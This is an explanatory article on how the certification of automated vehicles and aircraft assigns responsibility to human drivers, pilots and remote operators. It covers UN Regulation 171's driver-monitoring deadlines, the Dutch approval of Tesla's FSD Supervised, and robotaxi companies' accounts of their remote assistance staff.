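# Human-in-the-loop requirements in the certification of automated vehicles and aircraft, and whether a remote human can be responsible

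## How certification puts a human in charge of an automated machine

A human-in-the-loop requirement allows an automated machine to operate only if a person supervises it, can step in, or at least stands ready to do so. For cars and civil aircraft, these requirements mostly take effect through certification, in which a government, or a manufacturer working under government rules, establishes that a design is safe enough to use. The safety case for a design often depends on a person. A car that steers itself along a motorway but cannot recognise every hazard may still be certified, because a driver is expected to notice what the system misses. That driver is usually also held responsible for a crash. The person may instead be a pilot in a cockpit or someone at a screen far from the vehicle.

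### Routes to approval

In the European Union, and in most countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, a new car model needs type approval before it can be sold, which means that an authority has found that the design meets the rules. The maker applies to a national authority and supplies design documents and a representative vehicle for testing. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies this procedure to Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed while a driver supervises at all times. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals, so European makers can work to one common set of rules (European Commission, 2025).

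The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components, which include driver assistance systems. RDW examined Tesla's FSD Supervised on a test track and on public roads for more than a year and a half before approving it. The examination included how the car checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel.

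The United States has no such approval before sale. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), companies test their own vehicles and certify that they comply with federal safety standards. The agency checks afterwards, and if it finds a safety defect, the maker has to recall the vehicles. A European official can refuse to approve a system that does too little to keep its driver attentive, whereas in the United States this weakness usually emerges through complaints and crashes after customers have started using the system.

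Aviation authorities issue one certificate for the design of an aircraft type and another for the airworthiness of each individual aircraft. The airline also needs an operator certificate, and the pilot needs a licence. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the common standards, has extended this structure to aircraft flown from the ground, so an international flight by one needs a licensed remote pilot, a certificate of airworthiness and a certified operator. ICAO's council adopted the operator rules in 2024, to apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Remotely piloted aircraft that share airspace with crewed ones face the same certification requirements, and authorities keep drones that cannot meet them away from other traffic.

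Aviation regulators therefore examine the pilot as well as the aircraft. Airline pilots need a separate rating for each large aircraft type they fly, but an ordinary driving licence covers almost any car, including one with an assistance system the driver has never used.

### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

Most of the law and nearly all of the industry describe automated cars by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering society SAE International. The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting, and planning and signalling manoeuvres.

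- Level 0: the person drives, and the system only warns or steps in for a moment. Automatic emergency braking is the familiar case.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a distance to the car in front, belongs here.
- Level 2: the system does both, but the person still watches the road and must correct any mistake at once. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reviewer riding hands-free on a Californian highway had to grab the wheel when the car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle that it had failed to detect.
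- Level 3: the system watches the road, within stated conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. Mercedes sold such a system, Drive Pilot, in the United States. It worked on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, as Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, describes.
- Level 4: the system drives within a limited area or set of conditions and copes with its own failures there. The robotaxis in San Francisco are the everyday example.
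- Level 5: the system can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. Nobody sells one.

Two of these boundaries matter most for responsibility. Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road moves from the person to the system, which engineers then call an automated driving system (ADS) rather than driver assistance. Between Levels 3 and 4, the system also takes over the fallback role. At Level 3 that role belongs to a fallback user, a person who need not watch the road but must drive when the system issues a request. Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu* (2026) reports that under the Czech rules in force since January 2026, this user may read but not sleep and has a few seconds to respond. If nobody takes over, a Level 3 car may simply stop in its lane, whereas a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk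 condition, a stable stopped state, without anyone's help. The ISO edition of the standard, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), illustrates this with a complete power failure.

SAE International's levels of driving automation apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. The levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, whatever that person actually does, so a vehicle can keep its level even when that expectation is wrong. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

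Carmakers have lately been retreating from Level 3 towards Level 2, which relies most on the driver to supervise. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and attributes this to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the maker's liability once the driver is allowed to look away. The newest S-Class launched in the US without Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes a plan to improve the Level 2 system first and then go directly to Level 4, some time after 2030. Private cars are therefore likely to keep relying on a supervising driver for years.

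### The human roles

Companies use words like "teleoperation" for quite different jobs done by people outside the vehicle. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) collects the competing terms and explains how the SAE standard separates them. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving task in real time over a data link. In remote assistance, the system drives throughout, and a person gives it information or advice, such as a suggested path round an obstruction, when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote monitoring means watching the vehicle without driving or assisting it.

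Anyone operating a machine over a link faces latency, the delay between something happening at one end and the signal reaching the other. In aviation, the link that carries commands up and flight data down is called the C2 (command and control) link.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can do | How quickly they must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | The road, directly | Steer, brake or switch the system off | At once, often with no warning |
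| Fallback user | Anything; need not watch the road | Take over the driving | Within seconds of a request |
| Remote driver | Camera pictures and vehicle data | Steer, brake and accelerate over the link | At once, minus the time lost to latency |
| Remote assistant | Whatever the vehicle sends with its request | Advise, confirm or suggest a path | No real-time deadline; the system keeps driving or waits |
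| Remote monitor | Position, condition, perhaps video | Alert colleagues, passengers or emergency services | As the employer's procedures lay down |
| Pilot in command | The sky, the instruments, the crew | Fly by hand, override the autopilot, divert | Seconds near the ground, often minutes in cruise |
| Remote pilot | Instruments and sometimes video, over the C2 link | Fly the aircraft from a ground station | As for a pilot on board, minus latency |

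The rows are less distinct in practice. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that if a Level 4 car gets stuck and a remote person has to drive it out, the car drops to Level 1 or 2 for that stretch, so a driverless vehicle gains a driver mid-trip. They also found that the definition of assistance is hard to apply when a remote person tells the car what an unknown object is. This looks like advice, but recognising objects is part of the driving task, which only the system should perform at Level 4. They classified such help as assistance but conceded that its proper category was unclear. The classification matters because a remote driver has a driver's duties, while a remote assistant, on most readings, does not.

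### Four meanings of "responsible"

Disputes about these roles go wrong partly because "responsible" has at least four meanings. Calling a party responsible can mean that it has a duty to do a task, that it caused a harm, that it owes compensation, or that it deserves blame or punishment. In an ordinary car crash, one driver often fits all four descriptions, so one word is enough in everyday speech.

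Automation splits them among different parties. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at night in front of a lane closure and requests help. Ines, the remote assistant on shift, has the duty to answer. Her video feed shows a clear path round the cones, so she confirms it, and the taxi hits a road worker as it pulls out. The taxi's sensors had detected him, but a faulty update from an outside software supplier made the system discard him as clutter. Ines could not see him because the operations manager had cut the side cameras from her feed to save on data charges, and had kept them off despite two written warnings from staff. The taxi company owns the vehicle, and in this invented country the owner pays the injured whether or not it was at fault.

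Ines had the duty and carried it out. The supplier's update caused the taxi to drive at a man its sensors had detected, though Ines was also a minor cause, since the taxi would not have moved without her confirmation. The taxi company owes the compensation. The manager, who knew of the danger and left it in place, deserves the blame, though the supplier may well deserve some too for its testing.

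Responsibility also depends on the level of automation. If this had been a Level 2 car with someone behind the wheel, the driver would have had the duty to watch for road workers, and might well have had to pay damages too. S&P Global treats the manufacturer as liable from Level 3 upward. That is a fair guide to how the industry thinks, though national law decides actual cases.

The four meanings also differ in how far a rule can settle them. A regulator can create a duty by writing it down, and a legislature can decide who pays, but neither can make a person the cause of a crash. The law determines whom courts can punish, but whether someone deserves punishment depends on what they knew and were able to do, which an entry on a certificate doesn't change.

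### The driver and the pilot in treaty law

The assumption that somebody is in charge of a vehicle predates automated driving. Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Its drafters were thinking of someone at a steering wheel or behind a team of animals, which the same article covers. The article does not specify where the driver has to be, which allowed people to argue later about whether it permits remote driving. The United States never joined this convention, but it did join the 1949 Geneva convention, which also requires a driver.

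The parties loosened the rule in stages. From March 2016 they allowed systems that take over driving tasks, provided that the systems met UN vehicle regulations or that the driver could override them or switch them off (International Diplomat, *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*). The rule still assumed that a vehicle had a driver. Article 34 bis came into force on 14 July 2022 (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2021). Under it, the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with domestic law on its operation (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021).

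The accompanying definition limits this to systems that carry out the whole driving task, including watching the road, so a Level 2 car still needs its driver. The article has effect only in countries whose own rules provide for such vehicles, so a car that may legally travel without a driver in one country may need one across the border. A UN technical regulation on complete automated driving systems, No 185, is not yet in force. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, the date of notice from the United Nations (2026). The phrase "deemed to be satisfied" is a legal fiction that removes the need for a driver without assigning anyone the driver's duties, which range from checking that passengers wear seat belts to stopping after a crash. Each country has to decide who takes on those duties.

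The equivalent rule for aircraft is Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. It forbids flying an aircraft "without a pilot" over another country without that country's special authorisation, and requires states to control such flights so that they do not endanger other civil aircraft. ICAO interprets "without a pilot" as meaning that no pilot is on board, a reading its member states endorsed in 2004. Under this reading, an aircraft counts as pilotless whether a person flies it by hand from the ground or it follows a program with nobody monitoring it.

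ICAO's *Annex 2*, the international rules of the air, nevertheless gives the remotely flown aircraft a commander. It defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator designates as being in command and charges with the safe conduct of the flight, and it has a matching definition for a remote pilot in command. An aircraft can thus be pilotless under the treaty but have a pilot in command under the rules made under that treaty. Both definitions assign the duty by designation, but they do not cover how much that person can see, how long a command takes to arrive, or how many other aircraft are on the same screen.

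Road rules have the same gap. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and warns regulators against underestimating what they demand of people who supervise one. Others think a named and trained person, even a remote one, remains the best safeguard available. The two sides disagree about when a rule that names a human gives that human real control.

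## The view that the driver or pilot always answers

The oldest view is that the person at the controls answers for an automated vehicle, whatever the machine is doing at the time. Aviation law applied this rule to pilots long before cars could steer themselves. UN Regulation No 171 applies it to driver assistance, and RDW took the same position when it approved Tesla's supervised system. Tesla's terms also make the driver responsible for driving, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

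Much of the view's appeal is practical. After a crash, the police and the injured need to know at once whom to question, and that is easier if the answer doesn't depend on which software was active just before the impact. By giving one human the final say and making that clear to them, the rule also guards against the person assuming the car will brake while the car's designers assume the person will.

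Existing traffic laws are also written for drivers, including speed and alcohol limits that differ from country to country. If the driver stays in charge, a new system can go on the road without anyone rewriting those laws.

Another argument is that drivers have a motive to pay attention, because they are in the car that may crash and may also lose their licence. If drivers knew that the manufacturer would be held responsible for everything, some would start reading their messages. The argument is strongest for things people choose to do, such as picking up a phone. It is weaker for a mind that wanders after forty uneventful minutes, because the driver doesn't choose to let it wander and may not notice.

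The remaining argument is that designers can prepare a machine only for situations they have imagined or have data about. Other situations arise on the road and in the air, and a person may cope with them by using general knowledge of how the world works.

### The pilot in command

Under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that demands immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, though the Federal Aviation Administration can ask for a written report afterwards. ICAO's Annex 2 has similar provisions for international flights and makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain still answers for the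 flight while the autopilot or the co-pilot is flying.

The captain's responsibility comes with the power to refuse to take off, divert to another airport or ignore an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. US Airways Flight 1549 is the best-known case of a pilot using that power well. In January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of the Airbus A320 about two minutes after it left New York's LaGuardia airport. The procedure for losing both engines was written for a failure at cruising altitude, where the crew would have far more time to work through the steps. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit well before the checklist called for it, which kept the electrical supply going. He chose to land on the Hudson River, and the flight computers helped by keeping the aircraft from stalling. All 155 people on board survived.

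Drivers have a similar responsibility to airline captains but few of the same supports. A captain has a rating for the aircraft type, a co-pilot, regular medical checks and limits on working hours. UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that neither the drafters nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the manufacturer's instructions.

### What Regulation 171 asks of the car

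The key definition in Regulation 171 states that "only a driver is in charge and responsible for vehicle dynamic control". Dynamic control means much the same as the dynamic driving task, and the assistance system only helps with it. The drafters add that an assistance system, unlike an automated driving system, does not transfer responsibility.

The definition applies only "for the purpose of this UN Regulation", which binds carmakers and approval authorities. The drafters say that they do not intend to impose requirements on drivers, whose duties still come from national traffic law. Carmakers have to design every function so that the driver can do the job set out in the definition.

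Several requirements follow from this. The system may start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. The driver must be able to override the system by braking harder than it does or by turning the wheel, which may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The driver must also be able to switch the system off at any time. The maker has to ensure that a driver with a realistic reaction time can control whatever the system does, including when it fails.

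The driver is also there to cover known gaps. Makers must list the conditions under which their system works and any limits that the car cannot detect for itself. They must then convince the approval authority that the car's inability to detect these limits does not make the system unsafe. The drafters also concede that a system may not follow every traffic rule in every country, because the rules are too complex and varied, but they write that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". This builds the argument from surprises into the conditions of approval, and the word "deemed" shows that it is an assumption.

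To back up the assumption, UNECE's text requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The hands count as disengaged as soon as they leave the steering control. The system tracks the driver's gaze, or head position when gaze is hard to determine or the head gives an earlier sign. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and the manufacturer needs a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

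### Eighteen seconds at 130 km/h

If a driver ignores the car's warnings, they escalate until the car stops itself. The original text sets the latest moment for each step. At 130 km/h, the motorway limit in France, a car covers 36.1 metres every second. The longest sequence for a driver who looks away and never looks back is as follows.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered |
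|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take over at once (a direct control alert) | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begun to bring the car to a stop | 650 m |

The final deadline comes at 18 seconds, ten seconds after the first escalated warning. By then the car has travelled 650 metres and has only begun to slow down. If it braked at a steady 3 m/s², for example, it would need another 12 seconds and 217 metres to stop.

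A driver who watches the road but refuses to hold the wheel gets more time. The car must tell the driver to hold the wheel within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. A stronger request must follow within another 10 seconds, and the stopping response within 10 more. The total is up to 30 seconds, in which the car travels 1,083 metres at the same speed.

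These are upper limits, so a maker may start with a stronger warning, skip stages or stop the car sooner. The car continues to steer and keep its distance throughout, and its emergency braking stays available, but it may not begin a lane change or any other manoeuvre while warning the driver. If the driver causes more than one such stop, the maker must prevent the system from being switched on again for the rest of the trip.

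The full sequence is therefore less alarming than the 650-metre figure suggests, and most of the danger probably lies elsewhere. For a crash to happen, the driver must be looking away when the system meets something it can't handle. Looking away for four seconds is enough, and at this speed the car travels 144 metres in that time with no warning to the driver. If there is a stationary lorry in that stretch and the system fails to recognise it, the later stages never begin.

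The drafters wrote that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation. They also wrote that monitoring can pick up physical signs but is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A driver who faces the road with both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else passes every check in the table. These two admissions are a problem for the view that the driver always answers, because an improving system makes its human backup worse in a way that the car can't detect.

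### Hands-off driving and the later amendments

The original regulation, in force since September 2024, left blank the paragraphs on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres started by the system, marking them "reserved". The 01 series of amendments provided for both, according to the proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The 02 series goes further. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), explains that a car may, for example, start overtaking without waiting for the driver to confirm. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it elsewhere, including in towns. ETSC, an independent road safety campaign group, has become the most persistent critic of these rules.

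The same amendments tighten the supervision of drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists enhanced monitoring of disengagement, new warning strategies and mandatory reporting of safety-critical incidents to the authorities. The 18-second sequence comes from the original text, so it does not establish the limit for a hands-off car approved under the 02 series.

When the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed the draft in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative asked much the same. The chair of the task force that wrote the amendments replied that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to repair faults in the previous one. This explains why the amendments keep coming, but it doesn't answer the request for evidence. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but recorded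 a reservation, because it thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

The 02 series does move the driver's daily experience in that direction, but it does not change the driver's legal role. Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, calls the result a grey zone. He considers asking people to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then step in within a split second "a recipe for disaster".

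The countries that apply the UN rules adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Commission explains that amendments go through the same six-month objection period as new regulations, so the 02 series cannot yet be in force in early December. It will probably take effect around the same time as the new UN rules on fully automated driving, which countries adopted at the same session. Those rules will take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

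Meanwhile, some regulators also proposed extending the 01 series to let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes a May 2026 session at which China's expert objected that the category didn't fit Chinese road classes, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party amended the text and sent it on for a vote in November. The task force has now paused its work until it receives new proposals and more experience from the road.

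### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised through Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for technology that doesn't fit the common rules. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) notes that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. The main difference is the location, because Tesla's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities and on country roads while the car decides on manoeuvres by itself.

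RDW notes that BMW and Ford already had European approvals for hands-free driving on motorways, Ford's through the same article. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says Tesla's system also departs from current law in how it chooses its speed, which can adapt to surrounding traffic when the detected limit is uncertain.

RDW says that a car with FSD Supervised is "not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. It adds that reading a newspaper is neither permitted nor possible, because the system requires signs of attention and eventually locks out a driver who keeps failing to give them. Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who runs RDW's type approvals, said in Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) that the product is driver assistance, regardless of what Tesla calls it.

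RDW gave a fuller account of its work in June, after questions in the Dutch parliament. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, some in heavy city traffic and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars drove in Europe with the system. It compared these cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but lacked FSD Supervised, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. Tesla must now report to RDW every month, instead of once a year as the law normally requires.

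This is a serious body of work, and the comparison with recent Teslas is sensible. ETSC wants to know whether assisted driving adds anything to the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires, so the right baseline is cars with that equipment but without FSD Supervised. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* maintains that independent research has found no such benefit and that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of one. RDW could settle part of the argument by publishing its figures, but it says that manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can release.

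RDW has also weakened its claim. In April it said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly and continuously. By June it said the system was "at least as safe as" them.

The system's road record so far offers some reassurance that it does not often fail badly, but the record is too short to reveal much about deaths. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands, "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW, which did not define "relevant". Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary traffic would produce about 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres. Even if the system were four times as deadly as ordinary traffic, there would be a 62% chance of no deaths over that distance.

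Some of the data was also disputed. Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026). RDW's account of its own tests is the stronger part of its defence, because an approval based only on Tesla's marketing figures would be hard to defend.

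ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise worse as a system appears more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. This is ETSC's main objection, and even perfect data about the machine would not answer it. ETSC also objects that the EU has no independent body to investigate crashes involving such systems. It wanted the approval process to wait while US authorities investigated possible defects in Tesla's software. RDW answers that the American and European versions aren't comparable.

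Tesla has made its position harder to defend. Holding the driver responsible every time is fair only if Tesla really expects drivers to watch the road, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would soon in effect allow American drivers to text while using FSD. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 US states, and a driver who did so because of Musk's statement would still be responsible under Tesla's terms.

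In Europe the system has become stricter since the approval. The Dutch version originally let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone (UA.News, *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*). Regulation 171 bars drivers from setting a default margin above the limit the car detects. In November RDW approved a 10% cap on the margin, which now returns to zero each time the car starts, and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. It later approved changes that warn inattentive drivers sooner and require drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, where such speeds are legal. RDW called the first set of changes minor and stressed that the driver remains responsible.

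### The vote in Brussels

RDW's approval is valid only in the Netherlands unless other countries recognise it. Eleven had done so by late November, with Italy the latest. To extend it to the whole EU, the member states must vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which meets in private. At least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

The committee has not yet voted on the system. RDW made its case there on 5 May, and further discussions followed on 30 June and 6 October. Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reports that the next meeting has moved from 1 to 15 December and that its draft agenda mentions a "possible vote" for the first time. The committee may still postpone the vote, and as of early December 2026 the EU has neither approved nor rejected the system.

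An EU vote in favour is far from certain. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries where the system is legal hold 28.6% of the EU's population. Adding Germany would raise the share to 47.1%, and adding France as well would raise it to 62.4%. That would make 14 countries, still just short of both the number of countries and the share of population required. A country that recognised the Dutch approval also doesn't have to vote for it in Brussels.

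Germany promised its support after Tesla agreed to the new name and the 10% cap. In June, Sweden asked for the system to be rejected unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed the speed limit at all. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France has refused to authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag found no public French position.

Officials who tried or studied the system had different impressions of it. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that a Danish official was impressed by how it performed in Copenhagen's rush hour. A Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, asked colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads. But Finland later recognised the Dutch approval.

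ETSC objects to the procedure as much as to the system. If the committee approves the system, Article 40 of the same EU regulation obliges the Commission to seek matching changes to Regulation 171. A decision about one company's product would then guide the rules for every company's. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that outsiders have no formal way to be heard before that decision. The complaint about secrecy is reasonable, particularly as RDW's figures are not public either.

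Either result would leave the driver legally responsible wherever the system remains in use, but a rejection would end that use. TechCentral.ie reports that, according to the Danish road authority, the Dutch approval would then lapse after six months, and the countries that had relied on it would have to withdraw their own approvals.

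## The view that the system drives and the remote worker only advises

A robotaxi has no one in the driver's seat to hold responsible. When its automated system cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request to an operations centre, where a worker views the camera images and replies. Robotaxi companies hold that the system drives throughout and the worker only advises it. On this view, the worker needs neither a driver's controls nor a driver's legal duties.

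Seven companies made the fullest case for this view in letters to a US senator, Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent questions about remote staff to Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which develop driverless passenger vehicles. All seven replied by the end of March.

### The companies' case

Motional's letter describes a typical exchange. A car arrives at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends the remote centre a picture and a plan for getting through. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage. The system then checks the car's surroundings again as it is about to move, and the car does not move if something is in the way.

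The companies emphasise that last check most. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate an Aurora lorry remotely, and that the lorry follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay what a worker proposes. Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

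The companies also argue that their vehicles are safe without the worker. Aurora's safety requirements allow for a request going unanswered, in which case the lorry does something safe by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox's robotaxis can likewise pull over without a connection. A remote assistant who stops responding for ten seconds mostly causes a delay, while a driver who did so would endanger everyone nearby, so the companies consider latency far less important for remote assistance than for remote driving.

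Waymo adds that its assistants don't watch over particular cars. They answer a request, usually within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for the next one, which may come from a different car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval pilot, therefore rejects Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Aurora does compare its staff with dispatchers, but it means those who advise human lorry drivers.

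The letters rely on the industry's own definition. In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, with Aurora in a leading role, published a best practice that allows a remote assistant to give information or advice but not to perform the dynamic driving task. Waymo had the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audit its programme against this document in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a remote centre, considered whether the work there was assistance or driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice. The audit is decent evidence that Waymo's staff do what the company describes, but it can't show that the consortium distinguished correctly between advice and driving.

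### What remote staff may do at each company

The letters agree on the principle but describe rather different jobs for the remote worker. The table combines the letters with follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a lorry requests it | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US |
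| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the car to move or stop | Las Vegas | US, except a few staff who cannot get one because of a disability |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | US |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, and drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years |
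| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a US team can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Philippine for staff there, about half the total |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene, suggest a path | More than one US centre | US |

Tesla is the clear exception to the claim that remote staff never drive. According to its letter, a worker may take direct control as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The worker can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated system grants access, and cannot then exceed 10 mph (about 16 km/h). While in control, the worker is a remote driver as the SAE standard defines the term. Tesla has already reported at least one crash during remote driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four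 new crash reports that the company filed with NHTSA, one of them formally classified as a remote operator collision.

Waymo's remote workers can come closer to driving than its general statements suggest. In its letter, Waymo denies that anyone can start driving one of its cars remotely, but it also describes a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. It calls this a prompt, but a person who decides that a car should move, and at what angle, is doing something very like driving.

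In a less obvious example, from May Mobility's letter, staff can approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The system proposes and checks the manoeuvre, but the vehicle may not carry it out without a person's permission, so that person does more than pass on a fact about the road.

Location and licences matter because they are the usual evidence that someone knows local traffic rules. Markey considers a Philippine licence no substitute for an American one. Waymo answers that it trains its staff in the Philippines on local US road rules, and that only its US team handles collisions and other complex events. All seven companies require their assistants to hold a licence, though Motional makes a few exceptions. That requirement is hard to explain if the assistants really do no driving, but Aurora gives a practical reason for it. A licence lets the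 company check an applicant's driving record.

### The figure that all seven withheld

Markey asked how often remote staff step in, and in what proportion of cases their input changes the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven companies told him. Waymo called the data a trade secret. May Mobility wrote that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead, and Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. Tesla skipped the question in its letter, going from 1(b) to 1(d).

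Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. That share is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so the percentages show that the kind of help has changed, but not how much help the cars need.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the claim that these vehicles are autonomous. The companies can fairly object to a raw count of requests, because at Waymo it would combine questions about whether to enter a junction with questions about whether a passenger has left the car or the seats are clean. It would also include requests that the car resolves before a worker replies, which Waymo reports are the vast majority. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions that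 altered the driving plan, which would exclude most of the trivial requests. If that proportion were very low, it would be some of the best evidence the companies could offer for their view.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that some of these workers are drivers in a real sense, even though they have no steering wheel. Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its vehicle "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task". Koopman replies that being in charge of a task isn't the same as performing all of it. Recognising whether a traffic light is red or green is part of driving, so a worker who tells the vehicle the colour has done part of the driving.

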